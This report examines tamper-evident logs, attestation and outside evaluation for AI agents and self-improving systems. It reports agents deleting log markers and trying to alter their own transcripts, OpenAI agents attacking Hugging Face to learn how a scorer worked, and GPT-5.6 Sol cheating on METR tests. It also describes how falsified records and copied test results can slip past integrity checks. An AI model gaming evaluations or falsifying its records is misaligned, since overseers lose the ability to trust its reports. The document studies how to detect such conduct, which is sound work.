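Checking a hash chain means working through it entry by entry, so proving that the first entry in a log of a million is genuine could take a million hashes, or 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree needs far fewer hashes.

The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This last hash is the root, and it serves as the checkpoint. For four entries with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$,

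$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b)\,\|\,H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check whether the second entry is in the log. The log's operator sends the entry along with an inclusion proof, which consists of the two hashes $a$ and $H(c \,\|\, d)$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $b$, hashes $a$ and $b$ together, hashes the result with $H(c \,\|\, d)$, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

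Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured a proof of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

Short proofs suit sealed tests because an auditor can check one result without seeing the others. The Flight Recorder puts only hashes and basic details in the tree and encrypts the full content of each event with its own key, so a developer can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But each event key is derived from a batch key, and anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

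A second kind of proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. If the four-entry log grows to eight entries, the new root is

$$\text{new root} = H(\text{old root}\,\|\,\text{hash of the second half})$$

The operator sends the hash of the second half, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. This is called a consistency proof. Most other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short, and the auditor doesn't need to read any entries.

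### Two histories of the same run

The operator of a log can also keep two different copies of it. An outside evaluator might see a copy in which version B scored 57, while the developer's team sees one in which it scored 47. Both receive valid proofs, and neither will notice anything wrong as long as the operator always shows each of them the same copy they saw before.

Readers who are shown different versions of a log will notice if they compare roots. A log can use outside witnesses to avoid relying on chance comparisons. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

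Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness won't do that, so the operator needs a dishonest or compromised one to keep both versions going. Witnesses see only hashes, so the developer can ask a competitor or a university to be a witness without revealing the test.

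Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of Merkle tree. Its logs now cover billions of certificates, which shows that the basic method works at that scale.

### Three designs for AI agents

Several recent designs apply these methods to agents. The Flight Recorder is software that sits between an agent and its tools. It builds a chain and a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a root on a public blockchain. aiAuthZ is a gateway on a separate machine that allows or blocks each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. PunkGo, the system in *Right to History*, is for people who run agents on their own computers. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which records them in a Merkle tree.

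| | Flight Recorder | aiAuthZ | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the log | Software around the agent's tools | Gateway on a separate machine | Separate program on the user's computer |
| Who holds the keys | The operator | The gateway | The program, on the same computer |
| Where checkpoints go | Public blockchain | Wherever the operator chooses to send them | Available for export, but not sent anywhere |
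| Typical time per action | 0.048 ms | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | 0.7 to 1.3 ms |

For a self-improving system, the first two rows matter most. If the recorder runs inside a harness that the agent can edit, a new version of the agent could change what the recorder writes. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its log markers did something similar. aiAuthZ protects against this best because the agent has no credentials for the gateway. Anyone with full control of the gateway can still rewrite its log, and Kodathala notes that only an outside checkpoint would reveal the change. The operator has to send these checkpoints and may forget to do so.

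PunkGo protects the log from agents that can use only its official interface. In one test, Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, and the entry no longer matched the original root. But a user or agent with administrator rights, which a coding agent may well have, could stop the program, change the entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this case from PunkGo's guarantees. Sending the exported roots to another party would at least reveal later changes to entries recorded before the last root sent.

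A combination of the three would probably suit an improvement loop better than any one alone. A gateway outside the agent's reach could write the log in a Merkle tree and send the tree's root hash to an outside party every round. The log would include the Flight Recorder's detailed fields, plus hashes of the evaluator and test set.

Privacy law can complicate permanent logs, since people may have a right to have their data deleted. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks. An auditor can then confirm that a decision happened but can no longer read all the information recorded about it.

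### What the protection costs

The times in the table aren't directly comparable, because the three teams measured different things on different machines. The Flight Recorder's 0.048 milliseconds is the total time to record an event. Writing a plain log entry took 0.020 milliseconds, so the protection added about 0.027. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Roughly one event in 100 took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to finish a batch and sign its checkpoint.

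Most of those measurements used simulated events. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 real events from a coding agent, and the protection added about 0.014 milliseconds per event.

Kodathala's figure looks too low for a full request. He says each decision includes two encrypted database writes, while PunkGo took around a millisecond, mostly on storage. The aiAuthZ figure may cover little more than the policy check, and it probably leaves out the network trip to the gateway.

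Even a full millisecond would hardly matter, because a single model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's experiments. PunkGo can record about 400 actions per second, which is enough for one agent but could slow a loop that runs thousands in parallel. Producing an inclusion proof also takes longer as the log grows, because the current code loads every hash first, which Merkle trees don't require. A proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical.

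### Does a blockchain add anything?

A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many computers, and its older entries are extremely difficult to rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it is the only place to store checkpoints without the parties first agreeing on someone to trust. They compared it with signed summaries, transparency logs (public Merkle-tree logs like those for certificates) and timestamping services, but didn't include any of these alternatives in their experiments.

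Their argument is strongest when the parties are strangers. If one company's agent harms another company, the two may never have chosen a common record keeper. But a developer and an outside evaluator have already agreed to work together, so the evaluator can keep the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler in such cases. Brömme also builds his design around a blockchain but says other services could fill the same role.

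A blockchain still requires some agreement, because readers have to learn which account belongs to the log. Otherwise, the operator could keep a second history under another account. Someone also has to preserve the log itself, because a root can't restore a lost entry.

The alternatives differ in what they detect. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the time, which shows that a developer fixed a test before a certain date. But it will timestamp two conflicting roots without comparing them. A transparency log with witnesses can detect the conflict, and so can a blockchain if everyone knows which account to check.

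Publishing checkpoints on a blockchain can cost little compared with the run itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 1,000 checkpoints would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a major blockchain, and $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it. At those prices, one checkpoint for each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would cost about $550 on Ethereum or 18 cents on the cheaper network, compared with $22,000 for the run. The estimates assume particular fees and exchange rates, which change a lot. Emailing each root to two organisations with no stake in the result would be simpler.

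### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, but the rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the date that *Right to History* gives, until an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed it. According to Zhao, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

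Article 12 requires logs but doesn't specify cryptographic protection. Whether it covers an agent depends on how the agent is used, so it may not cover a coding agent that improves itself in a research laboratory.

Two standards still in preparation would fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is meant to define common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to its summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage. Zhao found that it had moved to stage 50.20 on 28 August. In ISO's numbering, that stage normally means an eight-week final vote, so the standard was probably still unpublished in early October.

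The European companion, prEN 18229-1, covers the AI Act's record-keeping rules and includes requirements for identifying which events to log. It was open for comments in June and under approval at the end of September. Zhao had no access to either draft, and it is unclear whether either will require tamper-evident logs.

The clearest demand for tamper-evident records comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In September 2026, one of its working groups issued a first draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). As Zhao reports, the draft states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". It creates no legal duty and may change.

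AIMS's minimum fields also omit information that matters for tracing scores. They include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A record that an agent ran a test program would meet that minimum even if it omitted which tests the agent ran. In September 2026, Zhao separately proposed to NIST, the US standards agency, that evaluation records should name the exact object evaluated.

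## What can protected records not show when the system controls its own tools?

A hash chain with an outside checkpoint shows whether anyone has changed a log since the checkpoint (integrity). An auditor also needs to know whether the log contains every event (completeness) and whether each entry was true when the harness wrote it (truth), and the chain can't show either. If a harness skips the entry for a failed test or records the failure as a pass, the chain still passes verification, because the harness computes each hash from whatever it has written.

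*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a typical integrity test, in which researchers altered, deleted, reordered or forged entries in a ten-entry log. The log's check caught all 500 attempts. But the simulated attacker had no secret key and changed the log only after it was complete. A harness that holds the key can give a false entry a valid tag when it first writes the entry.

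### A false record with a valid hash chain

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that falsifies its record while it runs. This is a realistic worry, since agents tried to alter their own transcripts in July 2026. In 14 runs of aider, an open-source coding agent, a small added program left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, the program added a statement the model never made, that the agent had rerun the tests and they all passed. The hash chain over aider's own record still verified in all 28 runs. A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed the falsification in every run.

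The chain's result was nearly inevitable, since the chain was computed from the false record. The experiment is more informative about the second log, but the test was easy. The researchers knew what they had falsified, and they used only one harness, with a simple single-turn conversation.

Their second log, which they call a ledger, collects information at two points that the harness has to go through. A relay program between the harness and the model stores every request and reply. A monitor on the harness's other side records which processes start, how they exit and which files change. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger are possible omissions, and entries found only in the record are possible fabrications or rewrites.

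The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted it for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, this fault and a similar one involving rejected arguments left 37 of 412 tool calls out of the record. The affected records looked complete. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

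Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but only the framework wrote to it. A language model read the source code and gave a verdict on each framework. A second model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 and also found no qualifying record.

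### Can a careful reader spot the problem?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could notice inconsistencies in an altered log, using 115 records and a copy of each with one altered entry. They had first repaired their alteration method until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
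|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

In 74 to 91% of runs, the same three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on. A reader can evidently understand a record well without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 records with an invented statement, probably because they contained no output from the supposed test run. But it flagged only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, and 5 of the 13 honest ones. When asked only what had happened in the run, it repeated the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

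Comparing the records with the ledger worked much better. It caught 109 of 115 altered records that the researchers had not used to write the comparison rules. The false-alarm rate was less clear, because a harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, and the check has to make exceptions for it. The check flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions listed beforehand, but only one when it also used exceptions the researchers added after reading such records.

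The researchers therefore fixed all the rules before starting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. Every clean record failed when they compared it with the ledger from a different task, which shows that the rules were strict enough to flag a mismatch.

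A model that knew the rules and had the ledger entries found one gap. None of its 65 attempts to get newly written text past the check succeeded, but all 35 attempts to repeat a genuine sentence did, because the check only tested whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. An agent could therefore copy an old test result and place it after a later, untested change. A stricter rule lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record. After a small repair, this rule caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

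### Two histories with the same records

Readers have difficulty with omissions because there is a logical limit to what a log can show. Zhao considers an agent that took two permitted actions and logged both. In a second possible history, the agent also took a third, forbidden action and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so it cannot show whether every action was permitted.

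Write $R(w)$ for all the records an auditor has in history $w$, and $V$ for the rule that turns records into a verdict. If the two histories leave the same records, then

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2))$$

The two histories leave the same signed entries and the same checkpoints, so the rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict therefore has to return "undecidable". Signatures, checkpoints and a more skilled auditor can't change this.

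A claim about every action is much easier to refute than to support. One authenticated violation refutes it, even if most other records are missing. To support it, the auditor has to rule out unrecorded violations. That usually requires a record that the audited party doesn't write and that no relevant action can bypass, such as the log of a gateway that all outgoing email passes through.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The claim is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March. Each of these emails needs a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the approval server and the mail gateway keep separate logs.

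All three logs agree on the first email. For the second, the agent's log contains only a confirmation in its own chat window, and the server's log has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone refutes the claim. The part of the server's log covering the third email was lost, so the logs can't show whether anyone approved it. The gateway's log shows four emails with attachments, but the agent's log lists only three. The logs can't show whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have sent it from the same account.

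Zhao's formal model assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The false statements in aider's records show that this assumption can fail. If an agent can invent entries, its log alone can't prove that an action took place, so an auditor needs the gateway's record for that too.

### 60 runs in the log, 100 on the test machine

The same reasoning applies to evaluation scores. Suppose an agent's signed log lists 60 runs of a test and gives the best score. The log passes every integrity check, but the separate machine that runs the test counted 100 runs over the same period.

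Whether this refutes the claim that there were only 60 runs depends on what the test machine recorded. A bare count isn't enough, because a developer might have launched the other 40 runs to check the machine. If each entry identifies the agent version, the test set and the account that requested the run, and only the agent can use that account, the verdicts are:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the test only 60 times | Contradicted |
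| The reported score is the best of all 100 runs | Undecidable, unless the machine saved the scores |
| The agent left out 40 runs because they scored badly | Undecidable, even if all 40 did score badly |

The effect of missing runs depends on whether the developer reports the best score or the average. In the earlier example, where every version truly solves 50% of tasks and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best of 60 runs should score about 61.6%, and the best of 100 about 62.5%, so learning about the 40 missing runs changes the expected exaggeration by less than a point. An average is much easier to distort. If the log leaves out the 40 lowest scores, the remaining 60 average about 53%, compared with 50% for the full set.

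A reliable count of all runs limits how wrong the log can be, even when some scores are missing. If there were 100 runs and the log contains only 60, of which 45 passed, the logged pass rate is 75%. The real rate is between 45%, if all 40 missing runs failed, and 85%, if they all passed. Without the count, nobody could tell how many failures might be missing.

Even if both records had shown 60 runs, the claim would still need evidence that every run had to go through the test machine. An agent with its own copy of the test could have run it a thousand times elsewhere and sent only its best versions to that machine.

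### What an independent record can miss

An agent may bypass the point where the record is made. In Kodathala's tests of an outside gateway, models that still had their built-in tools used those and never contacted the gateway. Dai and colleagues prevented this in their 84 runs by blocking every network connection except the one through their relay. At first, their harnesses also inherited the login for the ledger's database and could have inserted entries under the outside monitor's name. None did, and the later runs used separate accounts.

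Events inside a single process are also hard to observe from outside. A program could try 100 variants of an answer in memory, score each on development tasks, and output only the best. The monitor would record one process and one output, so its count of runs would be correct but a poor measure of how much selection had taken place.

Dai and colleagues' setup had a similar problem with the final tool output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so it never passed through the relay. The comparison missed two alterations in the 84 runs, one of which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output.

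The ledger can also accurately record a false message. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues altered failing test results before they reached either the model or the harness's record. The relay stored the false results as it received them. The process monitor exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, because it had recorded that the test program exited with an error. It raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

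That check relies on a working test program. If an agent rewrote the test to always succeed, the process would exit normally and the monitor would record a success. The ledger would show that the test file had changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the change repaired the test or just made it pass.

The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 short coding tasks. Each run lasted at most seven minutes, and one research team operated the ledger. Longer runs may involve more background processes and more ways to bypass the monitor. The overhead doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since the relay added about a millisecond per model call. The stored ledger was 2.8 times the size of the harness's record, mostly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

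### What hardware attestation adds

A test machine's owner can normally change the software on it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer designed to stop even the machine's administrator from reading or altering its contents. When code loads into the enclave, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The hardware then uses a protected key to sign a report containing the measurement, which can also include other data, such as the hash of a test result. This signed report is called a remote attestation.

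According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the recipient checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the measurement matches the expected code, and that the report contains a new random number the recipient supplied. The random number prevents someone from reusing an old report.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI benchmarks. The developer sends an encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test and signs a report that ties the score to hashes of the model, code and data. Outsiders can then confirm which model got the score on which test without seeing the model or the test.

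Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the price without an enclave, and the enclave price is about 48 times as high. They expect enclaves that support graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

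Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it works well. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used an enclave to prove that an agent's responses had passed through a particular safety filter. Their check detected every simulated change to the filter's code, the response or the report. But Llama Guard 3, their filter for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and the attestation was valid even when the filter made a mistake.

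An enclave could also faithfully run the time-limited benchmark that rewards programs for getting worse, and sign each misleading score. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a measurement identifies trustworthy code only if someone has audited the source and can reproduce the program from it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) links these steps by attesting both the build and the audit, so the source can stay private. Its prototype used Bandit, which scans Python code for security problems, so a clean report wouldn't show that a scoring program measures the right thing.

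A self-improving system's code keeps changing after the enclave starts. In Jin and colleagues' design, the hardware measures the safety filter first and loads the agent later. An agent that could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter without changing the original measurement. For an improvement loop, the enclave should measure the evaluator, run each new agent in a separate sandbox, and include the agent's hash in the report.

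Attestation doesn't make the record complete either. An enclave could sign a genuine report for each of the 100 runs, and the developer could publish only 60 of them. A run counter inside the enclave would help, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that a machine's operator may restore an enclave's older saved state. Unless the enclave can detect the restoration, the extra runs would disappear from the count.

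### Where can the checking stop?

Every check also relies on tools that someone could have altered. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described changing a compiler, a program that turns readable source code into a program the computer can run, so that it inserted a hidden way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Inspecting the login program's source would reveal nothing, but the change would still be visible in the compiler's own source.

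Next, Thompson made the compiler detect its own source and insert both changes again whenever it compiled itself. He could then remove the changes from the source. Anyone who inspected the clean source and compiled it with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler.

A self-improving system could create a similar problem, intentionally or not. Suppose an early version changes a library that the harness uses to write logs, and the developers later ask the current version to rebuild the harness from clean source. If the rebuild uses the altered library, the fault may survive. The developers should install the replacement using a copy and tools that the system has never been able to change.

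Thompson concluded that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software than to inspect it. Independent tools can also help. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, a colleague reportedly noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The colleague removed the hidden change by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, without using the altered version.

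David A. Wheeler later developed a systematic version of this idea. An auditor builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to build the same source again. If the build process is repeatable, the final program should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. A hidden change could escape detection only if the unrelated compiler, or another tool used in the comparison, had also been altered to hide it.

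For most improvement loops, checking can reasonably stop at components the system has never been able to change, as long as the evidence comes from at least two separate sources, such as a test runner installed before the first round and the model provider's record of calls. In Hearsay's 84 runs, the provider's copies matched the ledger for all 708 model calls. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72 to 74% of the calls.

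The same approach can reduce reliance on a single hardware maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several companies' enclaves, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. But this weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model or the test.

A second record helps only if it fails independently of the first. If each record has a 1% chance of missing an event, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 1 in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply if one administrator can edit both records.

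## Who should run the evaluation?

A company that builds an AI system, tests it and publishes the results controls both the system and the evidence about it. If its own models also do some of the building and testing, the company is much like an agent that grades its own work. Outsiders can help by holding or checking part of the evidence, but they usually depend on the company for access to it.

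### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much its model Claude does of the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

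Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Outsiders can read the scale, but they can't see the documents or check how the raters applied it. The result could be sensitive to small differences in judgement, because the raters put roughly two thirds of the work at AL3, one level below "leads". If they moved a tenth of that work up a level, the figure would rise from 26% to about 32% without any change in what Claude did.

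A shift of that size couldn't explain the whole rise since February, but outsiders can't measure the shift, if there was one. Anthropic could settle much of this by having people, and a model from another company, rate a sample of the same documents. It could also have one rater score both the February and the August records, which would distinguish a change in the work from drift in the judge.

Anthropic's monitoring figures have a similar gap. Its software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the software missed. Estimating that requires someone to try to get past the monitor, as METR did with Anthropic's internal monitoring systems earlier in the year.

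OpenAI announced a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reports that it met the goal, based on its own measurements. It defines an intern as an AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI disclosed that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI acknowledges that the relationship between these measures of activity and research progress is uncertain. It had also acquired much more computing power, which could account for some of the increase in experiments.

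The agents' success rate is more relevant evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and the measured success rate generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark for the intern, such as a minimum success rate on tasks of several days or a limit on human help, so outsiders can't tell from the data whether the system passed.

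The success rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the real rates could be higher or lower. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and wants the law to require companies to track this kind of progress publicly.

At present, such information comes almost entirely from what *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that companies and third parties could track. One is the capital share of research spending, which has the advantage that financial auditors already know how to check spending.

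A review from May shows what an outsider can contribute. METR examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic's conclusion could still be true, but people who read only the original report might not have noticed how weak the support was.

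### Outside evaluators make choices too

Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't guarantee a single objective score. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same data. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

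GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules or exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
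| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

In an invented example, a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. As with the Cybench puzzles, the model's real ability probably lies between the first two rates. Discarding the cheating attempts can skew the rate because models may cheat most on the hardest tasks. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative tasks.

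METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR, the outside evaluator, relied more on scores from OpenAI, the developer.

The choice of harness can matter just as much. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 games, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text it can work with at one time). The first score is better for comparing models, since every developer's model runs in the same software. The second is closer to what a customer who uses those features might get. A company that could choose which one to publish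 could raise its reported score by 37 points. An evaluator can limit this freedom by deciding which harness to use and how to treat cheating before the run, and by also publishing the results under the alternatives.

### Six days at OpenAI

Most outside evaluations test a model, but outsiders can also investigate what a developer's agents have already done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Afterwards, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

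For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its raw chain of thought (the text a model produces as it reasons). They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts.

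The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. They returned in early August to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and to run more experiments. They then noted in their second private report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and provided a fuller set of transcripts. Without that third visit, the published findings would have rested on less complete evidence, selected by the company. The final data still omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity.

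OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It defined the dates covered, and the scope left out earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private report. The published report states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

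METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators also knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. I think this is the most important limitation of the arrangement, because more transcripts or a longer visit would not remove it.

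METR has since called for more thorough investigations, which could take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The August investigation could do neither, because the training incidents and the fixes were outside its scope.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time for its next large investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and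 October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The evaluators' access to data affected their results. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, while METR got 1.9 times on the same kind of benchmark index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's data on models that Anthropic hadn't yet released, so nobody could have calculated METR's figure from public results.

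But the choice of method mattered more than the extra data. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative analyses, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. That lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The investigators could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private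 version. The public statement was consistent with that number but gave readers much less information.

Readers of METR's report face a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know there is a gap and roughly where it is, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what was in it.

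Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of voluntary safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a post saying that Cotra thought the threshold already looked crossed. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of where it stood. Outsiders can dispute the company's reading of its policy, but the company still decides how to respond.

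### Comparing the options

Internal teams, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company), contracted auditors and public institutes differ in what they can see and who can put pressure on them:

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything, at any time | Weakest, because the company employs the team and decides what to publish | Low for each extra test |
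| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's, for as long as the company allows it | Has another employer, but the company may control publication | Much skilled time, such as half a person-year for METR's work at Anthropic |
| Contracted auditor | Whatever the contract or the law specifies | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Fees, plus the company's staff time |
| Public institute | By agreement, unless a law gives it more | Doesn't need the company's money, but answers to a government | Public money for specialists and secure facilities |

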